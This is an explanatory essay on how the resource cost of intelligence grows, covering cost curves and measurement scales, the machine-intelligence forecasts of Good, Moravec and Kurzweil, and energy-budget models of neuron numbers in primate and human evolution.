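# Resource costs and the growth of intelligence in brains and machines

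## How the cost of intelligence can grow, and what would count as a limit

The growth of intelligence consumes resources, such as food and years of development for a brain, or chips, electricity and money for a computer program. If each further gain in intelligence requires more resources than the one before, growth might slow down or stop. Biologists, computer scientists and economists have all studied whether this happens, and whether the answer is the same for every substrate (the physical material that does the thinking, such as nerve tissue or silicon chips).

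For machines, the question goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and noted that designing machines is one of those activities. Such a machine could therefore design a better one. As Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Good implicitly assumed that this step can repeat, with each machine building a more capable successor. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, a process in which machines that improve machines raise their own ability faster and faster. The Singularity is a looser term for the period of radical change that some writers expect once greater-than-human intelligence exists.

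Mathematicians use "singularity" more narrowly, for a quantity that becomes infinite in a finite time. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes this from an explosion, which he defines as rapid growth far beyond the human level. He thinks the laws of physics probably rule out a singularity in the strict sense. An explosion could still happen, provided that each improvement does not require more resources than are available.

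### Two abilities without an agreed unit

"Intelligence" here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals in many kinds of situation. This is close to the definition favoured by Hutter, who cites a collection of more than seventy definitions. Ord reports that the AI researcher François Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency at learning, or capability per unit of input. By that definition, a system that gains skill only by consuming ten times the data has not become more intelligent. The broader definition is more useful here because asking what resources ability requires means keeping the two separate.

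"Physical capacity" means what a body can do by force and movement, such as lifting, running, carrying and keeping going. Each of these can be measured in natural units, such as kilograms or metres per second, but they can't be combined into a single total. A weightlifter and a marathon runner are both physically capable, and there is no standard way to convert kilograms lifted into kilometres run. Intelligence has the same problem and a worse one, because even its parts lack natural units. Nobody knows how many points of vocabulary equal one point of arithmetic, or whether the second point of arithmetic is the same size as the first.

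Measurement theorists sort scales by which operations on their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale only ranks things. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like degrees Celsius. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a capability score that a statistical model derives from test answers. A ratio scale also has a true zero, like weight. "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, so "twice as intelligent" has no clear meaning until someone defines it. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) attempts this by checking whether ability scores from different reference machines are proportional, as temperatures in kelvin and rankine are. The paper presents this as an empirical check on a possibility and leaves the question open.

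### Three cost curves

A cost curve is the relation between a level of ability and the resources it takes to reach that level. Suppose for the moment that a trustworthy scale exists. Let *I* be the level of ability and *C* the total cost, in joules, years, dollars or anything else that can run out. Three simple curves cover most of the argument:

- **Linear cost**, C = I. Each further level costs the same as the last.
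- **Power-law cost**, for instance C = I². Total cost rises as a fixed power of ability, here the square. Moving up from level *I* costs 2I + 1, so the price of the next step climbs steadily.
- **Exponential cost**, for instance C = 2^I. Each further level multiplies total cost by a fixed factor, here two, so the next step always costs as much as the whole climb so far.

If a system at level 1 gets a budget a thousand times larger, it reaches level 1,000 on the linear curve and about level 32, the square root of 1,000, on the square curve. On the exponential curve, level 1 requires 2 units, so the larger budget is 2,000 units, just short of the 2,048 (2^11) needed for level 11.

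| Cost curve | Cost of going from level 10 to 11 | Level after a budget 1,000 times larger | Level after a budget 1,000,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = I | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| C = I² | 21 | about 32 | 1,000 |
| C = 2^I | 1,024 | about 11 | about 21 |

When the resources needed grow exponentially with intelligence, writers often describe the relationship as "logarithmic returns". In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. This is the exponential curve with the axes swapped, as Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out, although it sounds milder.

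The names "power law" and "exponential" can also mislead about how steeply resource use grows. At high enough levels, resource use is always lower under a power law than under an exponential, but it can be higher before then. If C = I^20, multiplying resources by a thousand raises a system only from level 1 to about level 1.4, and the curve stays above 2^I until about level 143. Forethought derives exactly this exponent from an early scaling law for language models, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. An exponential can also grow slowly: if each level adds 1% to the total resources required, the total doubles only about every seventy levels.

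How quickly resource needs grow depends on the method used. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses multiplication as an example. A machine could multiply by looking up every answer in a stored table. The table would need 100 entries for one-digit numbers, 10,000 for two-digit numbers, and a hundred times as many for each extra digit, so storage would grow exponentially with the number of digits. The method children learn at school needs only the one-digit table and some rules for carrying, around 800 bits in all, and it handles numbers of any length. The storage needed for this method stays constant, but working time still rises with the number of digits, so the growth rate also depends on which resource is counted. Evidence that one way of building intelligence needs exponentially growing resources therefore leaves open whether another way would need less.

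### Budgets that grow

A resource budget is the energy, matter, time or money available to a brain, body or machine. For AI systems much of it goes on compute, the amount of calculation that it takes to train or run them. Engineers count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step on a computer. (Many writers also use "compute" for the equipment itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, uses it for chips, data centres and electricity, and describes these as a leading laboratory's main input.)

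With a fixed budget, growth eventually stops on all three curves, including the linear one. A budget of 1,000 units is enough to reach at most level 1,000 if cost is linear, level 31 if it grows with the square of the level, and level 9 if it is exponential.

Now suppose the budget starts at one unit and doubles every year, so that after *t* years it is 2^t. On the exponential curve, the system can reach the level where 2^I = 2^t, so *I* = *t*. Ability therefore grows linearly, by one level every year, for as long as the doubling lasts. On the square curve ability grows exponentially, doubling every two years, and on the linear curve it doubles every year. *NOVA* (2026) derives the general rule for power laws, applied to the cost of making discoveries with AI. An exponentially growing supply of compute still supports exponential growth in results, at the compute growth rate divided by the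 power in the cost curve.

Compute budgets can grow by a roughly constant factor each year, at least for a time. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to twelve leading AI models from 2012 to 2026 and estimates that training compute grew by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the factor at five. On the invented curve C = 2^I, those rates would add roughly 1.8 and 2.3 levels a year. Progress would be much slower if the budget rose by a fixed amount, such as 1,000 units a year. The system would be near level 10 after one year, level 11 after two, level 12 after four and level 13 after eight. Progress would never stop, but each level would take twice as long as the last.

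People can enlarge a budget by spending more or by getting more from each unit of spending. If engineers halve the price of every calculation, they in effect double the budget, which on the curve 2^I adds exactly one level. Progress against an exponential curve therefore requires repeated halvings, and *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) makes that requirement its central claim about AI. Forethought adds that cheaper calculation lowers the starting price but doesn't change the shape of the curve, so the next level still costs twice as much as the present one. Only a change of method, like the one in the multiplication example, replaces the curve.

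### Three senses of "limit"

People who say that intelligence has a limit may mean quite different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

A **physical ceiling** is a limit that no budget can overcome, because the laws of nature forbid the next step. The usual example in computing is the Landauer limit, the least energy a machine must release as heat to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* includes a scenario for 2035 in which computers would have to perform 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per joule, which would approach or pass that limit at room temperature, depending on how many bits one FLOP erases. Some tasks also have a ceiling. Hutter's example is noughts and crosses, which has a perfect strategy that children can learn and that no greater intelligence could improve on.

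A method can be possible in principle but need more resources than anyone has. Chess, for example, could be played perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. Hutter considers this infeasible in practice, though he allows that the universe may contain enough matter to build a machine that could do it. When the obstacle is money, the limit depends on who is paying and when. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing, and projections for the next generation run from $1 billion to $10 billion. A few companies can afford that, but a university cannot. According to Forethought, supporters of scaling were enthusiastic because they saw that spending could rise thousands of times over before it exceeded what a large company could raise. On the curve 2^I, where cost doubles with each level, increasing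 spending from $500 to $500 million would add about twenty levels, and going on to $10 billion would add only about four more.

**Gains too small to be worth their cost.** In this case, someone has the resources for another level of ability but no reason to spend them. Suppose each extra level is worth 1,000 units to its owner. With C = 2^I, the step from level 9 to level 10 costs 512 units and the step from 10 to 11 costs 1,024, so the owner should stop at level 10. With C = I², the owner should stop at level 500. With C = I, there is no stopping point, because each level costs only 1 unit.

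Spending can reasonably continue for longer if later levels of intelligence are worth more than earlier ones. Altman defends continued spending this way, even though intelligence grows only with the logarithm of resources. He claims that the social and economic value of "linearly increasing intelligence" grows faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If the premise holds, the conclusion is reasonable, since value would grow faster than cost. But the premise needs a unit of intelligence, and *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), a study of when larger language models pay for themselves, says the claim "does not seem well-defined". Revenue is easier to check. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) argues that exponential spending can last only while revenue grows fast enough to justify it, and says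 that revenue has grown fast enough so far.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

The three curves are based on the assumption that ability can be measured on a trustworthy scale. If it can't, "linear" and "exponential" partly describe the scale used. Suppose a program looks for misprints in books, and each doubling of its budget halves the number it misses.

| Budget | Misprints caught, out of 100 | Misprints in the text for each one missed | Times the miss rate has halved |
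|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 95 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 40 | 2 |
| 8 | 98.75 | 80 | 3 |

Every column describes the same program and the same spending. Measured by the share of misprints caught, the program is approaching a limit, since each doubling of spending brings half the gain of the one before and the score never reaches 100. The third column shows linear cost, since twice the money gives twice the score, and the last column shows exponential cost, since each additional point requires doubling the spending.

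Each column is valid, and which one to use depends on what the reader needs. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks a program's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, a score that cannot exceed 100%. The other wants the program to work alone for as long as possible, a score with no upper limit. Ord observes that the same progress in computer chess is linear in Elo ratings and exponential in the odds of winning. In Hutter's example, a chess program's score *I* climbs steadily towards a maximum of 1, but reporting 1/(1 − *I*) instead gives a score that goes to infinity. He finds the original scale more plausible, but offers this as a judgement about chess rather than a proof.

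Moving the zero of an ability scale or resizing its steps, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, keeps linear cost linear and exponential cost exponential, although the cost per step or the multiplying factor may change. A power law does not keep its form when the zero moves, because (I + 5)² is not a plain power of *I*. Describing cost as a power law therefore requires a scale with a true zero of ability, while describing it as linear or exponential requires only equal steps.

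Scales with equal steps are hard to build. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares human ratings of how demanding a task is with a calculated difficulty. One step up in the ratings corresponded to about 32 times the calculated difficulty for the volume of a task, but only 1.26 times for spatial reasoning, though both fits were loose. An overall score that averages such ratings would mix steps of very different sizes.

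It is safer to measure the resources a particular task requires. In the misprint example, catching 99 misprints out of 100 takes a budget of 10, whichever column is used.

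## What a thinking machine was expected to cost, from Good to Kurzweil

Early forecasters of machine intelligence had no scale of ability, so they estimated the cost of matching particular animals and people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good used a small lizard, a human baby and a baby Isaac Newton. He expected a machine with a baby's "latent intelligence" to cost many times more than one with a lizard's. Matching the baby Newton "and better" would then take only a "further small percentage increase in cost". People could educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

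Good thought the main problem in building a thinking machine was to reach the level of a lizard. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. Because the lizard's handicap is its small brain, builders would mostly be paying for a larger version of the same machine once they had reached that level.

Good guessed that the machine would arrive in 1978. He expected a high price because the human cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches for receiving signals. But he added that he might have overestimated the price, since electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons. By 1970, in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he was citing an argument that such a machine would arrive "within a few decades".

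### A hundred billion dollars, or a third of a Keynes

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that it might be possible to simulate all the neurons of a brain for about $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. These figures imply ten billion neurons. Elsewhere in the paper he puts the cortex at about five billion, which would halve the cost.

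The British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that a machine of ordinary ability would indeed be uneconomical, but that if people could build one at all, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. Human reproduction can't produce an ultraintelligent mind, so on this view Bowden was making the wrong comparison.

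Good argued that the machine would be worth its price. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes", because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, £100,000 million was $280 billion. On these figures, the machine would be worth nearly three million times its $100 billion cost.

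This has two problems. Good expected no more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to be provided, which is less than one three-hundredth of the cost. He also wrote that the machine's value could be positive or negative, since it might make the human race redundant. A very large value that could be either shows that the stakes are high, but it can't justify any particular expense.

### What supports the claim that doubling is enough

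Good gave no calculation for "double the cost", but his 1962 figures allow a partial one. Suppose the "small percentage" by which a baby Newton costs more than an ordinary baby is 5%. Doubling the ordinary baby's cost would then buy about 20 times Newton's advantage in ability if cost rises linearly with ability, 17 times if it rises with the square of ability, and 14 times if it rises exponentially. A machine with 14 times Newton's advantage over ordinary people would probably count as ultraintelligent. The doubling claim therefore follows fairly easily from the Newton claim on any of the three curves, provided that the same curve continues past Newton.

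Good's argument therefore depends mostly on the Newton claim, for which the 1962 essay offers no measurement. I think Good gets less support than it seems from the obvious evidence, which is that geniuses and ordinary people have brains of much the same size and material.

If Newton's brain contained no more tissue than other people's, then the arrangement of the tissue set him apart, and adding more tissue would not reproduce that arrangement.

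Good cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they aren't, tripling the number of neurons is not enough by itself to produce ultraintelligence.

His 1962 essay contains another possible route: machines could link up and act as one, without the delays of human speech. Double the cost would then at least buy two linked minds of ordinary ability. But two ordinary people who could share thoughts instantly would still not far surpass every clever person alive. The millionfold speed of electronics might make a much bigger difference, but a builder would get that speed with the first machine, without paying double.

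Good had also thought about why human brains are not larger, which matters because a limit on brains might apply to machines too. In a note to the 1962 essay he considered that a brain above a certain size, natural or artificial, might have "insuperable problems of organisation", as businesses and countries can. That would be bad news for doubling. He preferred explanations from anatomy:

- Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals.
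- The head may be about as large as it can be without making a person top-heavy.
- People may already be close to the greatest height that their bones can bear.

A machine has no neck or skeleton, so such limits would not stop it from growing. Good did not test either explanation, and he left out the energy that neurons use, which biologists have since measured. In another note, he reports R. A. Fairthorne's warning that experiments on small artificial networks may be misleading about large ones. Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but considered it "odds on" that it did not.

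### From neurons to calculations

Good multiplied a number of neurons by a fixed price per neuron, but that price was already falling fast. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls a chart he made in 1974 that put the price of a transistor at $100 in 1950, $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. If ten transistors could do the work of one neuron, Good's ten-dollar neuron would have cost ten cents by 1970, and the whole artificial brain $1 billion.

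Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked how many calculations per second a computer would need to do the brain's job, instead of pricing neurons. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec thought the computers were far too weak. In the early 1970s he estimated that the brain performs about a trillion switching operations per second. He figured that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme might match this in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

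Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used a different method. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement, and robot vision programs do the same job. The calculation has three steps:

1. The retina makes about a million detections per image and processes about ten images per second.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
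3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

The third step is the weak one, because it assumes that a cubic centimetre of any brain tissue does as much useful calculation as a cubic centimetre of retina. The result depends heavily on this assumption. When Moravec scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume in an earlier version, his estimate was a tenth as large.

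Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would make the numbers agree. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible, so the comparison is consistent with the estimate but doesn't add much support.

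Moravec agreed with Bowden about the economics. The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he saw no reason to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. He assumed 100 billion neurons, so this works out to a millionth of a cent per neuron, a billionth of Good's price. He expected home computers to reach his target before 2030.

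He also saw that, while every animal has to learn for itself, a factory could train a program once on a very large computer and spread the cost by copying the program into many cheap robots. The price of a machine's "brain" therefore leaves out most of what it costs to train the first one.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made similar forecasts with a higher estimate of the brain's speed. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reported at the time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected this much computing power to cost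 $1,000 by around 2023 and one cent by around 2037.

The law in the essay's title is Kurzweil's explanation of why prices fall. Each advance in technology provides better tools for making the next one, so the amount of calculation a dollar buys grows exponentially. Any technology eventually runs out of room for improvement, but by then a new one takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Kurzweil reported that the growth rate was also rising, with computer speed per dollar doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

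*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, sets out the mathematics. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises over time, which he calls double exponential growth.

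The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that power is proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil considers this assumption conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. But if good ideas get harder to find, so that power grows only with the square root of knowledge, then knowledge grows with the square of time, and power rises by the same amount every year instead of growing exponentially. If knowledge instead grew at a rate proportional to its own square, it would become infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil rejects this version because matter and energy appear to be finite.

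Kurzweil replied to the objection that exponential trends eventually run out of resources, as a rabbit population does when it fills a new habitat. He wrote in 2001 that technological progress draws on the growing order of the technology itself and the variety of its surroundings, and that both are "relatively unbounded". He expected limits on matter and energy to become important only after this century. But the double exponential growth in his model requires spending to keep growing exponentially, and the model assumes this without explaining who would pay.

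The 2005 appendix lowered the estimate of the computing power needed to reproduce what each brain region does to 10^16 calculations per second, and kept the date of 2023. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19. Kurzweil argued that even large errors in such estimates shift the dates by relatively few years, which is true as long as the price of computing keeps halving quickly. If computing per dollar doubles every year, a thousandfold error shifts the date by about ten years.

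| Forecast | Calculations per second to match a brain | Price | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | a few billion dollars | after about ten years of Apollo-scale effort |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | before 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2023 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, 2005 | 10^16 | $1,000 | about 2023 |

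These are forecasts about hardware, but Kurzweil sometimes treated them as forecasts about intelligence. He predicted that by about 2049, $1,000 would buy the computing power of ten billion human brains, and that machine intelligence would be billions of times more powerful than ours. On the exponential curve 2^I, ten billion times the hardware adds about 33 levels of intelligence, which may be a large gain but is not the same as being billions of times more intelligent. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his date for the Singularity, 2045, as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society.

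### How the forecasts have fared

Good's predicted date of 1978 was wrong by decades. The price forecasts were more accurate, and they can be checked against Kurzweil's later data. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after adjusting for inflation. Sources differ on how much computing power a dollar buys in absolute terms. David Honigmann's review of the book gives 48 billion calculations per second, Kurzweil gave 135 billion in an interview with Science Friday, and Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* gives 500 billion.

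| Calculations per second per dollar | What $1,000 buys | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 billion | 4.8 × 10^13 | about half | about 1/200 |
| 135 billion | 1.35 × 10^14 | 1.35 times | about 1/74 |
| 500 billion | 5 × 10^14 | 5 times | 1/20 |

On the two higher figures, $1,000 of computing passed Moravec's target years before his deadline of 2030. It fell short of Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 by a factor of 20 to 200, and adjusting for inflation since 2005 would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. His 2005 formula implied that computing per dollar would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times the growth he later reported. In 2024 he put the doubling time at about sixteen months, compared with one year in 2001. Growth therefore remained exponential but did not speed up as his "law of accelerating returns"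 had predicted. At the newer rate, a 74-fold shortfall would take a little over eight years to close.

Cheap hardware mattered more than McCarthy had expected. Kurzweil recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early neural network with a single layer, told him that adding more layers would overcome its weaknesses. Such networks needed more computing power and training data than researchers could afford, and they became widely successful only in the 2010s. By Kurzweil's count, a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969.

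No $1,000 computer of 2023 could do the general work of a person, even though such a computer may have met Moravec's target for matching the brain's computing power. Kurzweil had written in 2001 that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he expected researchers to get the software largely by copying the design of the brain. AI companies instead spent far more than $1,000 training large networks on enormous amounts of data. Kurzweil's 2024 book keeps his older dates of 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in a demanding written conversation, and 2045 for the Singularity.

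## Neurons against body mass in human evolution

Living neurons need food, which Good left out when he considered why human brains are not larger. An animal can eat only so much in a day, and that food must supply both its body and its brain. If neurons use enough energy, a species may be unable to have both a very large body and a very large number of neurons.

### What a neuron costs in food

In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (2011), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimated how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, the average neuron uses in three rodent and three primate species. For each species, she multiplied published measurements of glucose use per gram of brain in awake adults by the brain's mass, then divided by the number of neurons, which her own group had counted.

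| Species | Neurons in the brain | Glucose per gram of brain (µmol per minute) | Glucose per neuron (10^-9 µmol per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 71 million | 0.89 | 5.20 |
| Rat | 200 million | 0.68 | 6.10 |
| Squirrel | 472 million | 0.60 | 7.05 |
| Macaque | 6.4 billion | 0.36 | 4.93 |
| Baboon | 10.9 billion | 0.44 | 6.00 |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.31 | 5.44 |

The number of neurons in a brain varies about 1,200-fold, but the energy each neuron uses varies only 1.4-fold and shows no trend with brain size. A brain's energy use therefore rises linearly with its number of neurons. The average neuron uses (5.79 ± 0.76) × 10^-9 µmol of glucose per minute, which is about 6 kilocalories (kcal) a day per billion neurons. At that rate, a human brain needs roughly 516 kcal a day.

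Six species is a small sample, and the energy measurements and neuron counts come from different animals. Oxygen use per neuron, which Herculano-Houzel could check in only four of the species, varies 1.8-fold. Within each brain, a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains about 80% of all neurons. The average of 6 kcal applies across species only because the ratio of neurons between the two regions stays fairly constant. In humans, the cortex has about a fifth of the brain's neurons but accounts for almost half of its estimated energy use.

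If the resources a brain needs grow linearly with its number of neurons, they do not necessarily grow linearly with intelligence, because nobody has shown that each extra billion neurons adds the same amount of ability. The location of the neurons probably matters too. According to *Evolutionary neuroeconomic adaptations of fast-spiking neurons in the human neocortex* (2026), humans have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, more than whales or elephants, whose brains are much larger.

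### How many neurons a day's feeding can support

Gorillas can weigh up to three times as much as humans but have only about a third as many neurons. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, tried to explain this with a model of an animal's daily energy budget. It has four steps, in which *M* is body mass in kilograms, *N* is the number of neurons in billions and *H* is the number of hours spent feeding each day:

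1. **Food per hour.** For 11 species of non-human primate, they estimated how much energy an animal of that mass needs per day and divided it by the hours the species spends feeding. The best-fitting curve was 25.352 × M^0.526 kcal per hour, so doubling body mass raises the hourly yield by 44%.
2. **The body's needs.** Kleiber's law, a standard formula for how energy use grows with size in mammals, gives 70 × M^0.75 kcal per day. Doubling body mass raises this by 68%.
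3. **The brain's needs.** These are 6N kcal per day.
4. **The balance.** An animal can survive if H × 25.352 × M^0.526 is at least 70 × M^0.75 + 6N.

Large animals have to feed for longer because the body's energy needs grow faster with size than the energy gained per hour of feeding. For a given number of feeding hours, the number of neurons an animal can support first rises with body mass and then falls. At eight hours a day, the maximum is 53 billion neurons, at a body mass of 24 kg. With the same feeding time, a body of 115.5 kg would use all the energy the animal eats, leaving none for a brain. Ten hours a day would support up to 113 billion neurons, at a body mass of 64 kg.

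The table applies the model to a gorilla, an early human (*Homo erectus*, which lived from about 1.8 million years ago) and a modern human.

| | Gorilla | *Homo erectus* | Modern human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass (kg) | 124.7 | 58 | 70 |
| Neurons (billions) | 33.4 | 62 | 86 |
| Energy for the body (kcal per day) | 2,612 | 1,471 | 1,694 |
| Energy for the brain (kcal per day) | 200 | 372 | 516 |
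| Food per hour (kcal) | 321 | 215 | 237 |
| Hours of feeding needed | 8.8 | 8.6 | 9.3 |

Gorillas feed for almost eight hours a day on average and for up to ten in bad conditions. Orangutans, which feed for about as long, lose weight when food is scarce. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel concluded that no ape can feed for much more than eight hours a day for long, and that a gorilla with a brain as large relative to its body as a human's would need another two hours and twelve minutes. *Homo erectus* and later humans would also have exceeded the limit on an ape's raw diet. The two researchers therefore supported the primatologist Richard Wrangham's proposal that cooking removed the limit, because cooked food is easier to chew and digest and yields more energy.

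The argument for cooking is weaker than it looks. According to the model, *Homo erectus* needed slightly less feeding time than a gorilla, and gorillas live on raw food. *Homo erectus* seems to exceed the limit only if its calculated hours are compared with the hours that gorillas actually spend feeding, which average 7.8 in the data used for the model. The model predicts that a gorilla would gather about 2,500 kcal in that time, too little even for its body without the brain. The model's error for gorillas is therefore larger than all the energy a gorilla's brain uses. The model is more accurate for chimpanzees, orangutans and baboons, partly because its curve for food per hour was fitted to the same feeding times.

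The number of neurons an animal can support depends on the small difference between the energy it gathers and the energy the rest of its body uses, so it is very sensitive to the assumptions. A 70 kg human who feeds for eight hours gathers about 1,895 kcal and uses 1,694 on the body, which leaves enough for 34 billion neurons. *The Possible Role of Body Temperature in Modulating Brain and Body Sizes* (Lingam, 2022) added body temperature to the equations, assuming that warmth speeds up feeding more than it speeds up metabolism. Raising body temperature by 1.3°C increased the number of neurons from 34 to 85 billion, about as many as people have. Lingam offers this as a theoretical exercise and has no evidence that early humans were warmer.

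### The dispute over foraging and fire

*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* (Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues, 2016) assumes that an animal gathers *Q* kcal per hour whatever its size, instead of an amount that depends on body mass. It also raises the body's needs from 70 × M^0.75 to 103 × M^0.75 to allow for moderate physical activity. Apart from a small correction for the mass of the brain, the balance becomes H × Q = 103 × M^0.75 + 6N.

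By this equation, a 110 kg gorilla with 33 billion neurons needs 3,695 kcal a day. If it weighed 100 kg and ate the same amount, it could support 60 billion neurons, about as many as *Homo erectus*. Losing 10 kg saves the body about 240 kcal a day, enough for 40 billion neurons. In the original model, a lighter gorilla also gathers less food per hour, so after losing 10 kg it can support only about 6 billion more neurons.

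Cornélio and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between body mass and neurons is unlikely to have shaped human evolution. But the gorilla in their own example still gives up body mass for neurons, though at a much lower rate of body mass per neuron. Which rate is right depends mostly on the exponent of 0.526, which comes from calculated food intakes, mostly of plant-eating primates, and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.392 to 0.660. Lingam supports this exponent with a similar range, 0.5 to 0.583, by assuming that the food an animal finds depends on its speed and reach. Energy yield per hour can't be constant across primates in general, since a gorilla takes in about 30 times as much per hour as a marmoset. A constant yield is a more reasonable assumption for early humans, whose yield would have depended on their tools and prey as well as their size.

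If *Q* can change, a better way of getting food enlarges the whole budget. By the 2016 equation, a 70 kg human who gathers 500 kcal an hour, about twice the yield in the original model, can support 100 billion neurons with about six hours of foraging. Cooking can raise the yield, but so can hunting, better tools and a diet with more fat and protein. The anthropologist Karin Isler told National Geographic that in the 2012 model "the whole argument is mainly based on the gorilla". Gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which take a long time to supply much energy, and this alone might explain why their brains are not larger.

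Cornélio and colleagues also compared fossil skulls with traces of fire. Early members of the human genus had brains of 800 cubic centimetres or more well over a million years ago, compared with 375 to 550 for the earlier *Australopithecus afarensis*. The oldest site that the researchers class as strong evidence of fire control, Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, dates from about 790,000 years ago. Older burnt bones and ashes have been found, but lightning or other natural causes could explain them. This timing is evidence against cooking as the cause of the early brain growth, although small campfires could easily have left no trace after a million years.

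The reply's third argument rests on an experiment in which mice ate either raw or roasted beef for four days. The mice showed no sign of getting more energy from the roasted meat. This result is weak evidence about starchy roots and other plant foods, and it may not apply to humans. The reply makes it doubtful that cooking was necessary for the brain to start growing, but it leaves open whether cooking helped to supply the energy for the larger brains of later humans.

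### Savings from the gut, fat stores and slow growth

A species can also support a larger brain by using less energy elsewhere in the body. The human brain uses a lot of energy, yet humans at rest use no more energy per kilogram than expected from other mammals. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler argued that another organ must have come to use less, and they picked the gut, which is small for a primate of human size. *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling* (Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues, 2024) describes this expensive-tissue hypothesis, in which a better diet allowed the gut to shrink and the energy saved went to the brain.

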